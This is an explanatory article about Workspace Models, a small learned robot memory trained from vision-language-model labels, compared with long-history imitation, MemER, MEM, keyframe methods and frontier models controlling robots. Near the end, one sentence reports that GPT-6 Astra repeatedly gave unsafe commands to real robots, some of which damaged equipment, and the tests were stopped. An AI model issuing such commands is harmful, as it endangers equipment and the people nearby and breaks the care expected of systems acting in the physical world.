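# Workspace Models: a compact memory for robots, trained by large vision-language models

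## What did the researchers report in December 2026?

A Workspace Model is a small neural network that gives a robot a memory of what its camera showed earlier in a task. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University developed it for robot arms, and MIT announced it on 1 December 2026. During training, large vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and answer questions about them, mark the moments and objects that matter in recordings of the task. The Workspace Model learns to store that information in compressed form. Once the robot is at work, it uses only the small network for memory, not the VLMs, and plans its next movements in about a twentieth of a second. The robot succeeded in about 92% of attempts, averaged over four tasks that require memory, three simulated and one with a real arm. The best competing system, which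 kept a VLM running throughout to pick out useful past images, reached 67% and took roughly four times as long to plan.

The researchers describe this as amortising the reasoning of the large models, a term from accounting that means spreading a large cost over the period in which a purchase is useful. Here, computation done once during training is spread over all the robot's later attempts at the task. A VLM that helps a working robot has to run repeatedly in every attempt, whereas one that labels training recordings processes them only once, and the small network trained on those labels is then used in every attempt.

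### The team and the dates

Nitish Dashora, a doctoral student at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, led the project with Douglas Chen of Carnegie Mellon. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT and Max Simchowitz of Carnegie Mellon advised them, and Simchowitz also did much of the design of the network and the experiments. Idan Shenfeld helped set the direction of the work, and John Marangola contributed to the experiments with the real robot arm. A South Korean government programme for industrial technology and the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships funded the work.

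The team released the first version of its preprint on 17 September 2026, according to WATTBA's *Robotarm onthoudt wat hij niet meer ziet en reageert toch snel* (2026), a Dutch news report. The report also dates the team's presentation of the work to November, at the Conference on Robot Learning, an annual meeting on robotics and machine learning. Texas Robotics' *2026 Conference on Robot Learning* (2026) lists the meeting for 9 to 12 November in Austin, Texas.

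The work drew wider attention after Shipps (2026) described it on MIT's news site in *A new form of memory helps robots learn complex skills*. Dashora told Shipps that more people now use frontier models, the most capable ones available, to run robots, "but they take a long time to run". The team set out to reduce that delay. The researchers were surprised that their small network had a higher success rate than the large model, because they had designed it as a faster substitute.

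### One drawer out of three

In one simulated test, a robot arm opens one of three drawers, puts a yellow cube inside and closes it. A second arm, the one being tested, must then open the drawer that holds the cube. With all the drawers shut, the scene looks the same wherever the cube is, so the task requires the kind of memory the method is meant to provide.

At every time step the second arm's controller receives an *observation*, which consists of a camera image and a reading of the arm's own position from sensors in its joints. Roboticists call this reading proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are. The controller turns these observations into commands that move the arm. In the simulated tests it issues twenty commands a second, each with seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the gripper and one for how far it opens.

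The team collected *demonstrations* instead of writing rules for getting from the observation to the seven numbers. These are recordings of the task done correctly, which pair each observation with the movement that followed it. For the drawer task, a simple planning program produced 272 demonstrations, using the simulator's internal data to track the cube's location. For the task with the real arm, a person steered the robot by remote control 300 times.

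A network called the *policy* then learns to reproduce the recorded movements from the recorded observations. This is *imitation learning*, which here is ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the demonstrated movements. The robot does not practise or receive a score for success.

Now suppose that the policy receives only the current observation, *o*, and that the cube goes into each drawer equally often. At the moment when the second arm has to choose, the demonstrations contain practically identical observations followed by three different movements:

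$$p(\text{drawer 1} \mid o) = p(\text{drawer 2} \mid o) = p(\text{drawer 3} \mid o) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A policy that imitates the demonstrations perfectly reproduces these proportions, so it opens the right drawer one time in three. More demonstrations or a larger network would not help, because the input no longer shows which drawer is right, as it did while the drawer was open. Standard policies often receive the last two observations instead of one, but these are only a twentieth of a second apart. That is enough to tell which way something is moving, but far too short to include the open drawer. Giving the policy every earlier image would supply the missing information, but in practice this tends to make its movements less precise.

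All the policies that the team compared are of one type, *Diffusion Policy*, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works on the principle behind many image generators: start from random numbers and remove noise step by step until something usable remains. In training, the procedure takes a recorded run of movements, $A_t^0$, adds a known amount of noise, $\epsilon_k$, and has a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimate the noise from the spoiled version. The network improves by reducing the squared error of its estimate:

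$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}\big(\epsilon_k,\ \epsilon_\theta(A_t^0 + \epsilon_k,\ O_t,\ k)\big)$$

Here *k* is the noise level and $O_t$ is the information the policy receives about the state of the task. When the robot is working, the policy starts from pure noise, since it has no recorded run to start from, and repeatedly subtracts its estimates of the noise until a clean run of movements is left.

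This procedure helps when the demonstrations contain several different movements for the same situation. A network trained to give a single answer with the smallest squared error would average the three reaches, and the average may not lead to any handle. A Diffusion Policy can produce one complete reach instead, but which one it produces is random unless $O_t$ contains the information needed to choose between them.

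The policy outputs a run of movements called an *action chunk*. In the team's simulated tests, a chunk has sixteen commands. The arm carries out eight of them, which takes 0.4 seconds, and the policy then predicts a new chunk from fresh input. *Latency* is the time between receiving that input and having the next movements ready. During that time, the arm either waits or continues with a plan based on an older picture, and neither works well if the cube has moved. At twenty commands a second, commands are 50 milliseconds apart. The new system replans in 49 milliseconds, about one interval, while the competing system, which runs a VLM during operation, needs about four intervals.

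A Workspace Model leaves the Diffusion Policy unchanged but replaces the camera images in its input, $O_t$, with the *workspace token*. The token is a *latent vector*, a list of numbers (several hundred in this case) that a network has learned to produce, with no meaning assigned to any single number in advance. The Workspace Model computes a new token at each time step from everything observed up to then. Because the policy receives no images, the token must encode where things are now as well as past information, such as which drawer the first arm used.

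The Workspace Model relies on VLMs to identify what matters in a scene, such as the drawer rather than the shadow of the first arm. In the drawer task, one VLM receives single images from the demonstrations and a yes-or-no question about whether the first arm's gripper is holding the yellow block while a drawer is open. A second VLM points to the drawer in the image. The Workspace Model then learns to produce tokens from which another small network can reconstruct the features of the marked parts of the image. If a token lacks the information about the drawer, the reconstruction fails and training adjusts the model to correct this.

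### Three loose points in the press account

Shipps's article gives a fair outline of all this, but three of its phrases would mislead anyone who took them literally.

The team used two existing vision-language models (VLMs) and built neither, although a photo caption describes them as developed at MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Qwen3-VL, which answers the yes-or-no questions, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and MolmoPoint, which points to objects, comes from the American research institute Ai2, as WATTBA correctly reported. Both come in versions with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which makes them much larger than the Workspace Model but smaller than the frontier models that Dashora had in mind. The researchers contributed the small network and the procedure that turns the two VLMs' answers into training data. Because the VLMs already exist, another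 laboratory can repeat the work without developing one, and it can switch to a better one when one appears.

The team trains the Workspace Model and the policy separately, although the article also says that the Workspace Model trains the policy. The Workspace Model comes first and learns from the parts of the images that the VLMs marked. The team holds back a fifth of the data, keeps the version of the network that makes the smallest error on it, and freezes that version. It then runs the frozen network over all the demonstrations to produce a token for every time step. Finally, the team trains the policy to reproduce the recorded movements from these tokens.

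The Workspace Model is frozen while the policy trains, so errors in the policy's movements do not lead to corrections in the memory. If the VLMs had failed to mark the drawer, nothing in the first stage would have trained the token to record it, and the second stage could not have added it. The quality of the memory therefore depends on whether the VLMs' labels cover what the arm needs in order to act.

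The third phrase is "muscle memory". Shipps cautiously writes that the VLMs pass on "a kind of muscle memory" to the smaller model. A day later, Губайловский went further in *Большая ИИ-модель обучает «мышечную память» роботов, чтобы они стали быстрее и точнее*, a Russian news report, stating that muscle memory in this work is not a metaphor. He explains the term by distinguishing declarative memory, which people use to recall facts, from procedural memory, which lets them ride a bicycle or type without looking at the keys. A person with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, may lose the ability to remember events but still learn skills.

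The distinction is sound, but it counts against calling the token muscle memory. Muscle memory is skill that builds up over many repetitions and stays much the same from one occasion to the next. In this system, that describes the policy, which has learned from the demonstrations how to approach a handle, grip it and pull, and applies the same skill in every attempt. The token holds facts about the current attempt. If the cube goes into the first drawer today and the third tomorrow, the token has to change even though the policy network stays the same.

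A robot with only muscle memory would resemble the patient with the damaged hippocampus, able to open any drawer but unable to tell which one to open. The team observed something close to this in another simulated task, in which the arm must drop five cubes into a bowl, where they vanish from view, and then press a button. The Diffusion Policy without added memory picked up the cubes more quickly and effectively than any of the other systems, but it failed to press the button at the right time.

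Working memory is a closer comparison than "muscle memory". It keeps a few facts available for the task at hand, such as a telephone number between reading it and dialling it. The comparison is imperfect because a person remembering a number no longer has the page, whereas the Workspace Model computes each token from compressed versions of all the observations since the start of the attempt. Only the policy relies on the token alone. "Muscle memory" does convey that the robot reacts immediately to what is in front of it, without searching through old images.

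The name "workspace" comes from Global Workspace Theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, mostly outside awareness, and compete for room in a small shared workspace. The contents of the workspace then become available to all the other processes. The robot system borrows the bottleneck, passing a few selected facts from a large stream of input to the part that acts.

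## Why does a robot do worse when it is shown its whole past?

A task is *partially observable* when the current input is not enough to determine what to do next. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a real robot arm on such a task. The arm has to divide two or four cubes equally between two boxes that are too tall for the camera to see into. When one cube remains on the table, the image looks the same whether the arm started with two cubes or four, but the right box for the last cube can differ.

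*Chronos* (2026), a paper on long robot tasks, contains a formal version of this condition. Let $h_t = (o_1, \dots, o_t)$ be everything the robot has observed up to step *t*, and let $\pi^*(h_t)$ be the demonstrator's next action. A task requires memory if two histories exist for which

$$o_t = o'_t \quad \text{but} \quad \pi^*(h_t) \neq \pi^*(h'_t)$$

The fact that distinguishes the two histories need not be visual. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) points out that a robot arm can sense which end of an object is heavier only while lifting it. The robot may need this information for its next grasp.

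A robot's full history contains the information it needs, but a Diffusion Policy that received every past image never succeeded in the Workspace tests. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which were first developed in simulations of driving and walking.

### A brake light taken for a reason to brake

Imitation learning rewards a network for using any input that predicts the demonstrator's actions, even if the demonstrator didn't act because of it. A correlation between such an input and the actions is called spurious. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard can get a low training error by braking when the light is on. This fails on the road, because the light comes on only after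 braking has begun. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to rely on seeing a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

Past observations can act like the dashboard light because they contain traces of what the demonstrator was already doing. To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies for a simulated car on a hill, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. Both policies in a pair used the same network and demonstrations, but one also received the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. When the policies acted on their own, however, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, adding the number reduced the error on unseen demonstrations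 but lowered the score in the game.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted unseen recordings better than one without them, but drove little more than half as far and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The usual check on a trained network would have scored the worse driver higher, because it measures errors on recordings of the same demonstrator, where the spurious correlation still holds.

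### Repeating the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many such failures to one shortcut, repeating the previous action. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. Over a hundred recorded steps, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the driver starts to accelerate, so it scores 99%. On the road, the policy repeats its own previous action, so once it brakes at a light it never moves off. It can take this shortcut even without past actions as input, because it can infer them from consecutive images.

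To look for this *copycat* behaviour, Wen and colleagues trained policies for six simulated bodies. Each policy took two successive observations of the joint positions as input. They measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six bodies, and for the hopping robot the prediction error was about an eighth as large. A walking figure fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some running figures never started to move.

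The second observation nevertheless helped in five of the six cases. It raised the walking figure's score from 363 to 592, though the expert scored 2,428. Copying the previous action therefore removed much of the benefit of history but did not always make history harmful. Wen and colleagues more than doubled the walking figure's score, to 1,296, by training the network to discard information about the previous action that did not help predict the next one. Their method's gain was not significant with camera images.

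Copying probably doesn't explain the failures of Diffusion Policies. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated manipulation tasks. Older policies, which output a single best guess, copied too much. In Diffusion Policies, actions depended too little on the preceding ones, only about a tenth to a hundredth as much as in the demonstrations.

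Other spurious correlations can still mislead a Diffusion Policy. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested one that was given a history of images, using a real robot that had to scoop marshmallows into a bowl. The robot sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, or went back for more when it had already picked some up. The policy seemed to be replaying a demonstration regardless of what the camera showed.

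### Small errors and unfamiliar histories

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so they contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Suppose that a policy makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as the situation is familiar. In the worst case, one error takes it into unfamiliar situations where every later action is wrong too. An error at step *t* of a task with *T* steps then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, and the expected number of wrong steps is at most

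$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

When errors compound, the number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the task's length, $T$. If the policy could recover at once, the total would be only $\epsilon T$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step. At one error per thousand steps, a 200-step task would have 0.2 wrong steps on average with immediate recovery, but as many as 20 with compounding errors. Stéphane Ross and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2011. They also showed that a demonstrator can bring back the slower growth by repeatedly supplying the right action for situations the policy has reached, but this takes a lot of human effort.

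Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argued that causal confusion is simply a case of *covariate shift*, in which a policy's inputs differ from those in the recordings it was trained on. A car that brakes once by mistake has "braking" in its next input, which makes it brake again, and its inputs drift further from the recordings. They noted that in de Haan and colleagues' experiments the policy received everything that had influenced the expert, so no hidden cause could have misled it. With unlimited data covering every situation, ordinary imitation would find the right policy. On this view the fault lies in too little data or too limited a network, and more varied recordings should help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) does not choose between the names "causal confusion" and "covariate shift". It lists several fixes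 for particular cases and notes that nobody has shown any of them to work on another case.

A long history makes it much harder to collect recordings that cover every situation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each step could turn out in only two ways, there would be 1,024 histories of ten steps and more than a million of twenty. Sobol Mark and colleagues imagine a robot that has to add two spoonfuls of sugar to a cup of coffee and misses the spoon several times before picking it up. The scene then looks just like one in the demonstrations, so a policy that receives only the current image gets a familiar input. A policy that receives the full history still has the misses in its input, and no demonstration contains them.

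Sobol Mark and colleagues tested whether better training could solve this without more data. In their simulation, a robot enters the code 1112134 on a keypad whose buttons change places in every attempt, so it has to count its presses. The team trained the policy's image-processing network to predict this count as well. This improved its accuracy on unseen demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had evidently learned to count from cues that were reliable only in the demonstrations. Workspace Models could have the same problem, since they also learn what to retain from labelled demonstrations.

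### One glimpse of the goal

Dashora and colleagues illustrate the trouble with history in a much simpler setting. An agent starts at $x_0 = 0$ on a line and has to reach a goal *g*, either −1 or +1, at step *L*. It receives *g* only once, at a random step between 1 and *L*. An agent that remembers fewer than *L* steps may forget the goal before it needs it and have to guess. The team trained policies on the full history, varying *L* and the number of demonstrations. Success fell as *L* grew, and seemed to level off even when the team added demonstrations.

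The toy task has no camera images and nothing to grasp, and the agent has to remember only one of two values, so visual clutter cannot be the whole reason why long histories hurt performance. Part of the decline may come from having too few examples. Among 200 demonstrations, the goal appears at any given step about 20 times if *L* is 10, but only twice if *L* is 100. That would not explain why success levels off, because more demonstrations would supply more examples of every step.

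The experiment does not separate the possible causes, and a different network might have done better. It also can't show how a long history affects a robot's handling of objects, because it used only a point on a line. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this with nearly 200 policies in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, and their results are more favourable to long histories. In one simulated task, an arm had to push a block to the centre of a table, withdraw, and push the block back to the side it had come from. Policies with long histories did badly with 24 demonstrations but well with 48 or 96.

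Agarwal and colleagues also counted how often the arm returned the block to either side, correct or not. When policies with long histories returned the block, they usually chose the correct side, even after only 24 demonstrations. They remembered where the block belonged but had trouble pushing it there. Grasping tolerates small errors better than pushing, and when the arm could grasp the object, 12 demonstrations were enough for reasonable performance.

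The design of the network also mattered. When there were few demonstrations, policies did better if the network attended to each past observation separately instead of joining them all into one long vector. A transformer design from earlier research failed in many of the tests, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that such choices gave long histories a worse reputation than they deserve. They trained each policy only once, however, so chance may account for some of the differences. Their longest simulated history had 80 observations, which would cover only four seconds at the rate of the simulated Workspace tests. Within those limits, their results suggest that long histories can work but need more data and a suitable network.

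### Predicting the past as well as the future

Torne and colleagues kept the long history and changed what the policy has to predict. An ordinary Diffusion Policy of the kind they describe outputs only future actions. In *past-token prediction*, it must also reconstruct the actions already taken:

$$\hat{a}_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t})$$

Here *k* is the number of past steps and *h* is the number of future steps. The network has to retain information from earlier observations to reconstruct the earlier actions, which counters the weak dependence on the past that Torne and colleagues had measured. While the robot is working, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past is closest to the robot's actual past actions. Using five candidates instead of one raised the success rate by about five percentage points on three difficult simulated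 tasks.

To save computation, the team first trained the image-processing network on short histories, then froze it and stored its outputs for the second stage. This matched the results of ordinary training in a fifth of the time. With histories of 16 steps, policies trained with past-token prediction were nearly perfect on two long simulated tasks. Policies without history, or with history but without that objective, stayed below 30%. Across four tasks with real robots, policies trained with past-token prediction averaged 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but without that objective scored close to zero on three of the four.

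Later tests gave mixed results. Sobol Mark and colleagues tried a version of the method on four other real-robot tasks, with these success rates:

| Task | Current image only | Plain history | Past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one of two mugs in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Sort a stack of three pieces, then rebuild it | 6.5% | 21% | 52% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% |
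| Find a key in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |

"Workspace Models" attributes the pattern to how much the past actions reveal about the state of the task. Rebuilding the stack involves different movements from taking it apart, so a network that can reconstruct its past movements also knows which stage it has reached. In the search for the key, the arm pulls back from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so the movement doesn't show which happened.

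Researchers also disagree about what produced the original gains. Agarwal and colleagues' policies already predicted past actions, a standard option in the Diffusion Policy code, and some still failed. They found that part of the success in most of their tests came from freezing the image-processing network, which Torne and colleagues had treated as a way to save computation. But Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing it made their history-based policies considerably worse.

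Even when past-token prediction works, it preserves what the robot did more directly than what it saw. In the Workspace drawer task, the other arm puts the cube away, so the tested arm's earlier movements may be the same whichever drawer is used. Training the network to reconstruct those movements would do little to make it retain where the cube went.

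## What does it cost to keep a large model running while the robot works?

If the robot's own movements don't reveal where the cube went, something else has to get that information from the camera images. Several groups use a large model that runs throughout the task and gives the policy only a short record of the past. The policy then doesn't have to process a long history, but the robot depends on a model that takes from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds per answer. Dashora and colleagues also point out that each robot needs either an expensive graphics processor or a paid connection to a model elsewhere.

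Many of these systems have two levels. A VLM at the upper level works out what to do next, and a faster policy at the lower level turns that into movements. The lower level is often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which is a VLM trained further to output robot movements.

### Eight remembered images

*MemER* (Sridhar, Pan et al., 2025) describes a two-level system from Stanford University. The upper level is Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 50 demonstrations per task. At each update it receives the task, the last eight images from each camera and up to eight older images it has selected. It outputs a short instruction, such as to look in the left bin, and nominates any recent images worth keeping. The lower level, a version of the VLA π0.5, receives the instruction, the current images and the arm's position, but no history.

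The recent images overlap from one update to the next, so the VLM often nominates the same event several times. To remove the duplicates, the system groups nominations that are no more than five images apart and keeps only the middle one from each group. For example, if the VLM has nominated images 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the memory keeps images 3 and 10.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MemER on three tasks with a real arm, making 20 attempts at each. In one, the robot had to find three toys in turn in opaque bins without searching any bin twice. In another, it had to put exact numbers of scoops of peanuts and jelly beans into two bowls. In the third, it had to clear two shelves, dust both and put the objects back in their places. MemER retrieved 59 of 60 toys and was off by a total of one scoop across the 20 counting attempts. When the upper level received only the current images, the robot retrieved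 32 toys and was off by 61 scoops. A person giving the instructions in place of the VLM did about as well as MemER, with 58 toys and no wrong scoops.

The upper level updates about once a second, and the lower level plans about twice a second. They run on separate servers, so the arm can follow the latest instruction while the VLM prepares the next one. Giving the VLM the last 32 images, about 16 seconds of history, raised its response time to one second, close to the longest delay the team considered tolerable. That version retrieved 47 toys and was off by 12 scoops. The team also tried two larger models over the internet, GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but they took 10 to 15 seconds to answer and the robot failed completely.

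### Fifteen minutes in a kitchen

Eight images may be too few for a job that lasts a quarter of an hour. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, therefore divide the memory by age. (Marcel Torne also led the earlier work on past-token prediction.) Video covers the most recent seconds, and a running text summary covers everything before that. The upper level rewrites the summary as the job proceeds:

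$$(l_{t+1},\ m_{t+1}) \sim \pi_{\text{HL}}(\,\cdot \mid o_t,\ m_t,\ g)$$

In MEM, a large model takes the goal *g*, the current observation $o_t$ and the old summary $m_t$, and produces the next instruction $l_{t+1}$ and a new summary $m_{t+1}$. The summary drops details that no longer matter. For example, after putting away a green, a blue and a yellow bowl, the robot needs to remember only that three bowls are in the top right cabinet. A language model wrote the training summaries for recorded attempts, using labels that showed which steps had succeeded. Like the Workspace Model, MEM uses a large model to prepare training data, but it also needs one to write the summary during the task.

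The video part saves computation by limiting which pieces of the images the network compares. A standard network of this kind divides each image into *n* small patches. Comparing every patch in *K* images with every other takes on the order of $n^2K^2$ operations. MEM compares patches within each image and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch at earlier times, which takes about $Kn^2 + nK^2$. For six images of 256 patches, that is roughly a sixth of the work. The network then passes on only its representation of the present moment, so the rest of the VLA processes no more visual data than it would for a single image. With four cameras and one high-end H100 processor, this keeps the response time within the few hundred milliseconds the team allows.

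In the longest tests, robots had to fetch everything for a recipe or clean a kitchen, which meant washing dishes, wiping counters and closing the cabinets afterwards. Torne and colleagues ran each policy ten times on each task or recipe, and found that the robots needed both the video memory and the text summary. Without video, the robot could get stuck washing the same plate because it couldn't tell how long it had been washing it. It needed the text summary to remember older events, such as having opened a door that it still had to close.

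A plain list of all past instructions worked much worse than the rewritten summary. If the robot fails twice to pick up a bowl, the list contains "pick up bowl" three times, which is rare in demonstrations that mostly go well. This is the same covariate shift that affects policies with long image histories, but in text. The rewritten summary stays the same until the robot has the bowl.

MEM also performed as well as the same VLA without memory on difficult handling tasks that don't require memory. Torne and colleagues attribute this largely to training on varied robot recordings and internet video, which makes spurious correlations less likely. If they are right, a company with enough data can give its policy recent images without losing precision, but a laboratory with 272 demonstrations of one task can't count on the same result.

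### A memory that arrives three seconds late

MemER's lower level doesn't receive the remembered images, and Sobol Mark and colleagues object that this fails when the robot needs its memory partway through an instruction. Their method, Big Picture Policies, sends the selected images directly to a Diffusion Policy. Once a second, Google's Gemini 3 Pro receives the current image from the robot's wrist camera and the one from the previous query, and answers a yes-or-no question about an event, such as whether a drawer has been opened. The first "yes" after a "no" marks a *keyframe*, which the policy receives from then on together with the current image. The Keyframe method that Dashora and colleagues compared with the Workspace Model follows this design.

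Gemini takes three to five seconds to answer. The robot carries out 50 commands a second, so 150 to 250 commands pass before the policy receives an image of the event. To prepare it for this, Sobol Mark and colleagues hide the newest keyframes during training:

$$\mathcal{K}_t^{\Delta} = \{k \in \mathcal{K}_t : k \le t - \Delta\}$$

Here $\mathcal{K}_t$ contains the times of all keyframes so far, and the delay $\Delta$ is three seconds. The policy learns to act without an image of anything that happened in the last three seconds.

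This method averaged a 54% success rate on the four real-robot tasks, compared with 32% for past-token prediction. It succeeded in 65% of attempts at the marshmallow task, 60% with the mugs, 56% with the stacked pieces and 33% in the search for the key. Most failures came from situations missing from the demonstrations, such as dropping the key inside a drawer. A few came from wrong answers by the VLM, which sometimes classified an empty-handed drop as a successful scoop.

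The delay caused some failures in the mug task, where the robot had to choose its next action soon after grasping a mug. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested a version without the VLM, in which the policy received the first image of the attempt, showing which mug was in the machine. This version succeeded 70% of the time, so the VLM's errors and delay may have lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. With enough demonstrations, a policy with plain history did as well as the keyframe method on this task, so more data can sometimes replace the VLM. Sobol Mark and colleagues suggested training a faster model to detect the keyframes, an idea close to the Workspace Model.

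### Does a stronger model make a better memory?

According to Dashora and colleagues, a stronger model summarises the past more reliably but takes longer to answer, and the robot may fail if the summary omits something it needs. A medium-sized VLM can write text fairly quickly, but text loses visual detail. Selected images preserve that detail but take more computation. Even the team's own Keyframe system, which doesn't wait for an internet service, needs about a fifth of a second to plan.

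The MemER experiments complicate the first part of this argument. Sridhar and colleagues tested the models on recorded attempts, so that delay played no part, and counted how often each one gave the right instruction. Their seven-billion-parameter model was right 80% of the time in the toy search, 67% in scooping and 87% in dusting. GPT-5 scored 15%, 43% and 67%, and the Gemini model never exceeded 21%. Both nominated too many uninformative images. Training on the task mattered more than general ability, so in this case the slower models also had worse memory.

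Those were models from 2025, and the trade-off shows more clearly in newer results. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMem*, built a two-level system around a VLM with four billion parameters. It keeps selected images, a list of past instructions and a few written facts, such as the original colours of objects. They compared it with other systems on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require memory. One of these was Embodied-Astra, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

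| System | Success on RoboMME | Time per call to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| MemER | 42% | 0.7 s |
| AgentMem | 70% | 0.8 s |
| Embodied-Astra | 92% | 18.3 s |

Hu and colleagues timed their own version of MemER and took Embodied-Astra's figures from its developers, so the comparison is approximate. AgentMem's lead over MemER shows that a better record can help a lot at almost the same speed. Using GPT-6 Astra improved results further, but calls took more than twenty times as long.

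Hu and colleagues also measured how much each kind of record contributed on six simulated tasks. With only a short window of recent images, the system succeeded in 24% of attempts. Adding older images raised this to 28%, adding written records raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 67%, so most of the benefit came from the text.

MemER gave the opposite result. Replacing its images with text reduced the number of toys retrieved from 59 to 40, and adding text to the images increased the scooping error from 1 to 13. But MemER's text consisted only of past instructions, so it left out any toy that the robot noticed while looking for another one. AgentMem's VLM learned to write down the facts that the task required. The amount of information lost in text therefore depends partly on what the model has learned to record. Dashora and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the Workspace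 Model with a two-level system that uses text summaries and a VLA, so their tests don't show whether their token would work better than a good written summary.

The record also has to reach the policy in a form it can use. AgentMem's upper level can mark a point in the current image, for example on the block the robot should grasp. When Hu and colleagues removed these marks and left only written instructions, success fell from 67% to 23%, even with the full memory. More detailed instructions raised it only to 25%. A Workspace Model avoids this problem because the policy receives the token itself.

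Some tasks need neither a large model nor a special memory. On a real robot arm, AgentMem and a VLA that received the last eight images each swapped two similar blocks in all 15 attempts. When the robot had to touch four points in an order that a person had just shown it, AgentMem succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts and the VLA in none.

### Frontier models at the controls

A more ambitious alternative is to let a frontier model control the robot and keep its own notes. Such a model needs no demonstrations of the task, whereas a Workspace Model needs hundreds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a July report from the AI company Anthropic, tested language models on a range of robot bodies, with instructions that varied in how directly they controlled the motors. On one set of simulated arm tasks, the models completed at most 5.5% of attempts.

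Two months later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested GPT-6 Astra on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. The model received camera images and chose where each gripper should move. Ordinary software, with no learned policy, then calculated the joint movements. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, while the best of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard reached 19.3%. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same set-up. The language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialised policies did not.

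GPT-6 Astra did particularly well on the memory tasks, with a 39% success rate. Among the ten leading entries, only one policy did better, with 47%, and the next best after these two reached 12%. GPT-6 Astra kept images from only the last two turns, but it kept all of its written notes and the records of its earlier movements. This is further evidence that text can hold much of what a robot needs to remember.

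On tasks requiring precision, it succeeded only 4% of the time, and several specialised policies did better. It missed objects on a moving conveyor belt and knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after the model repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment.

Success in simulation doesn't show that a model is fast enough to control a real robot if the simulation pauses while the model computes. In one test in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), the simulation paused during each of 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra. The calls averaged 40 seconds, so 30 seconds of simulated walking took about two and three quarter hours of computation. In 50 RoboDojo attempts, direct control by GPT-6 Astra used 1.13 billion tokens (the units of text and image data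 that such models process), or about 23 million per attempt. Sharing control with π0.5 nearly halved the token use.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports less extreme times for robot arms. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.8 minutes per attempt on one set of simulated tasks, roughly nine times as long as a family of specialised policies, and 28 minutes on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long. On real robots, repeated attempts and corrections could stretch a task to about 20 minutes. The wait before a movement can also be longer than a single model call, so *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) measures from the latest observation to the start of the next action, including any other tools the model uses in between.

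*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes these delays matter less by calling the model less often. The system, developed at Stanford and Caltech, uses GPT-6 Astra to direct a Unitree G1 humanoid through a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. The robot first explores the room and saves images, which the model uses to build a 3D simulation of the room. During a job, the model chooses a skill and a target, and the skill's own software controls the movement and reports the outcome.

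In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. When a person asked for their medicine, which was out of view, the robot used saved images to find the right drawer. These demonstrations show that the system can work, but not how often it does. They also suggest that parts of it are slow, since the video of the robot taking an object from a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed, compared with 1.25 times for most other skills.

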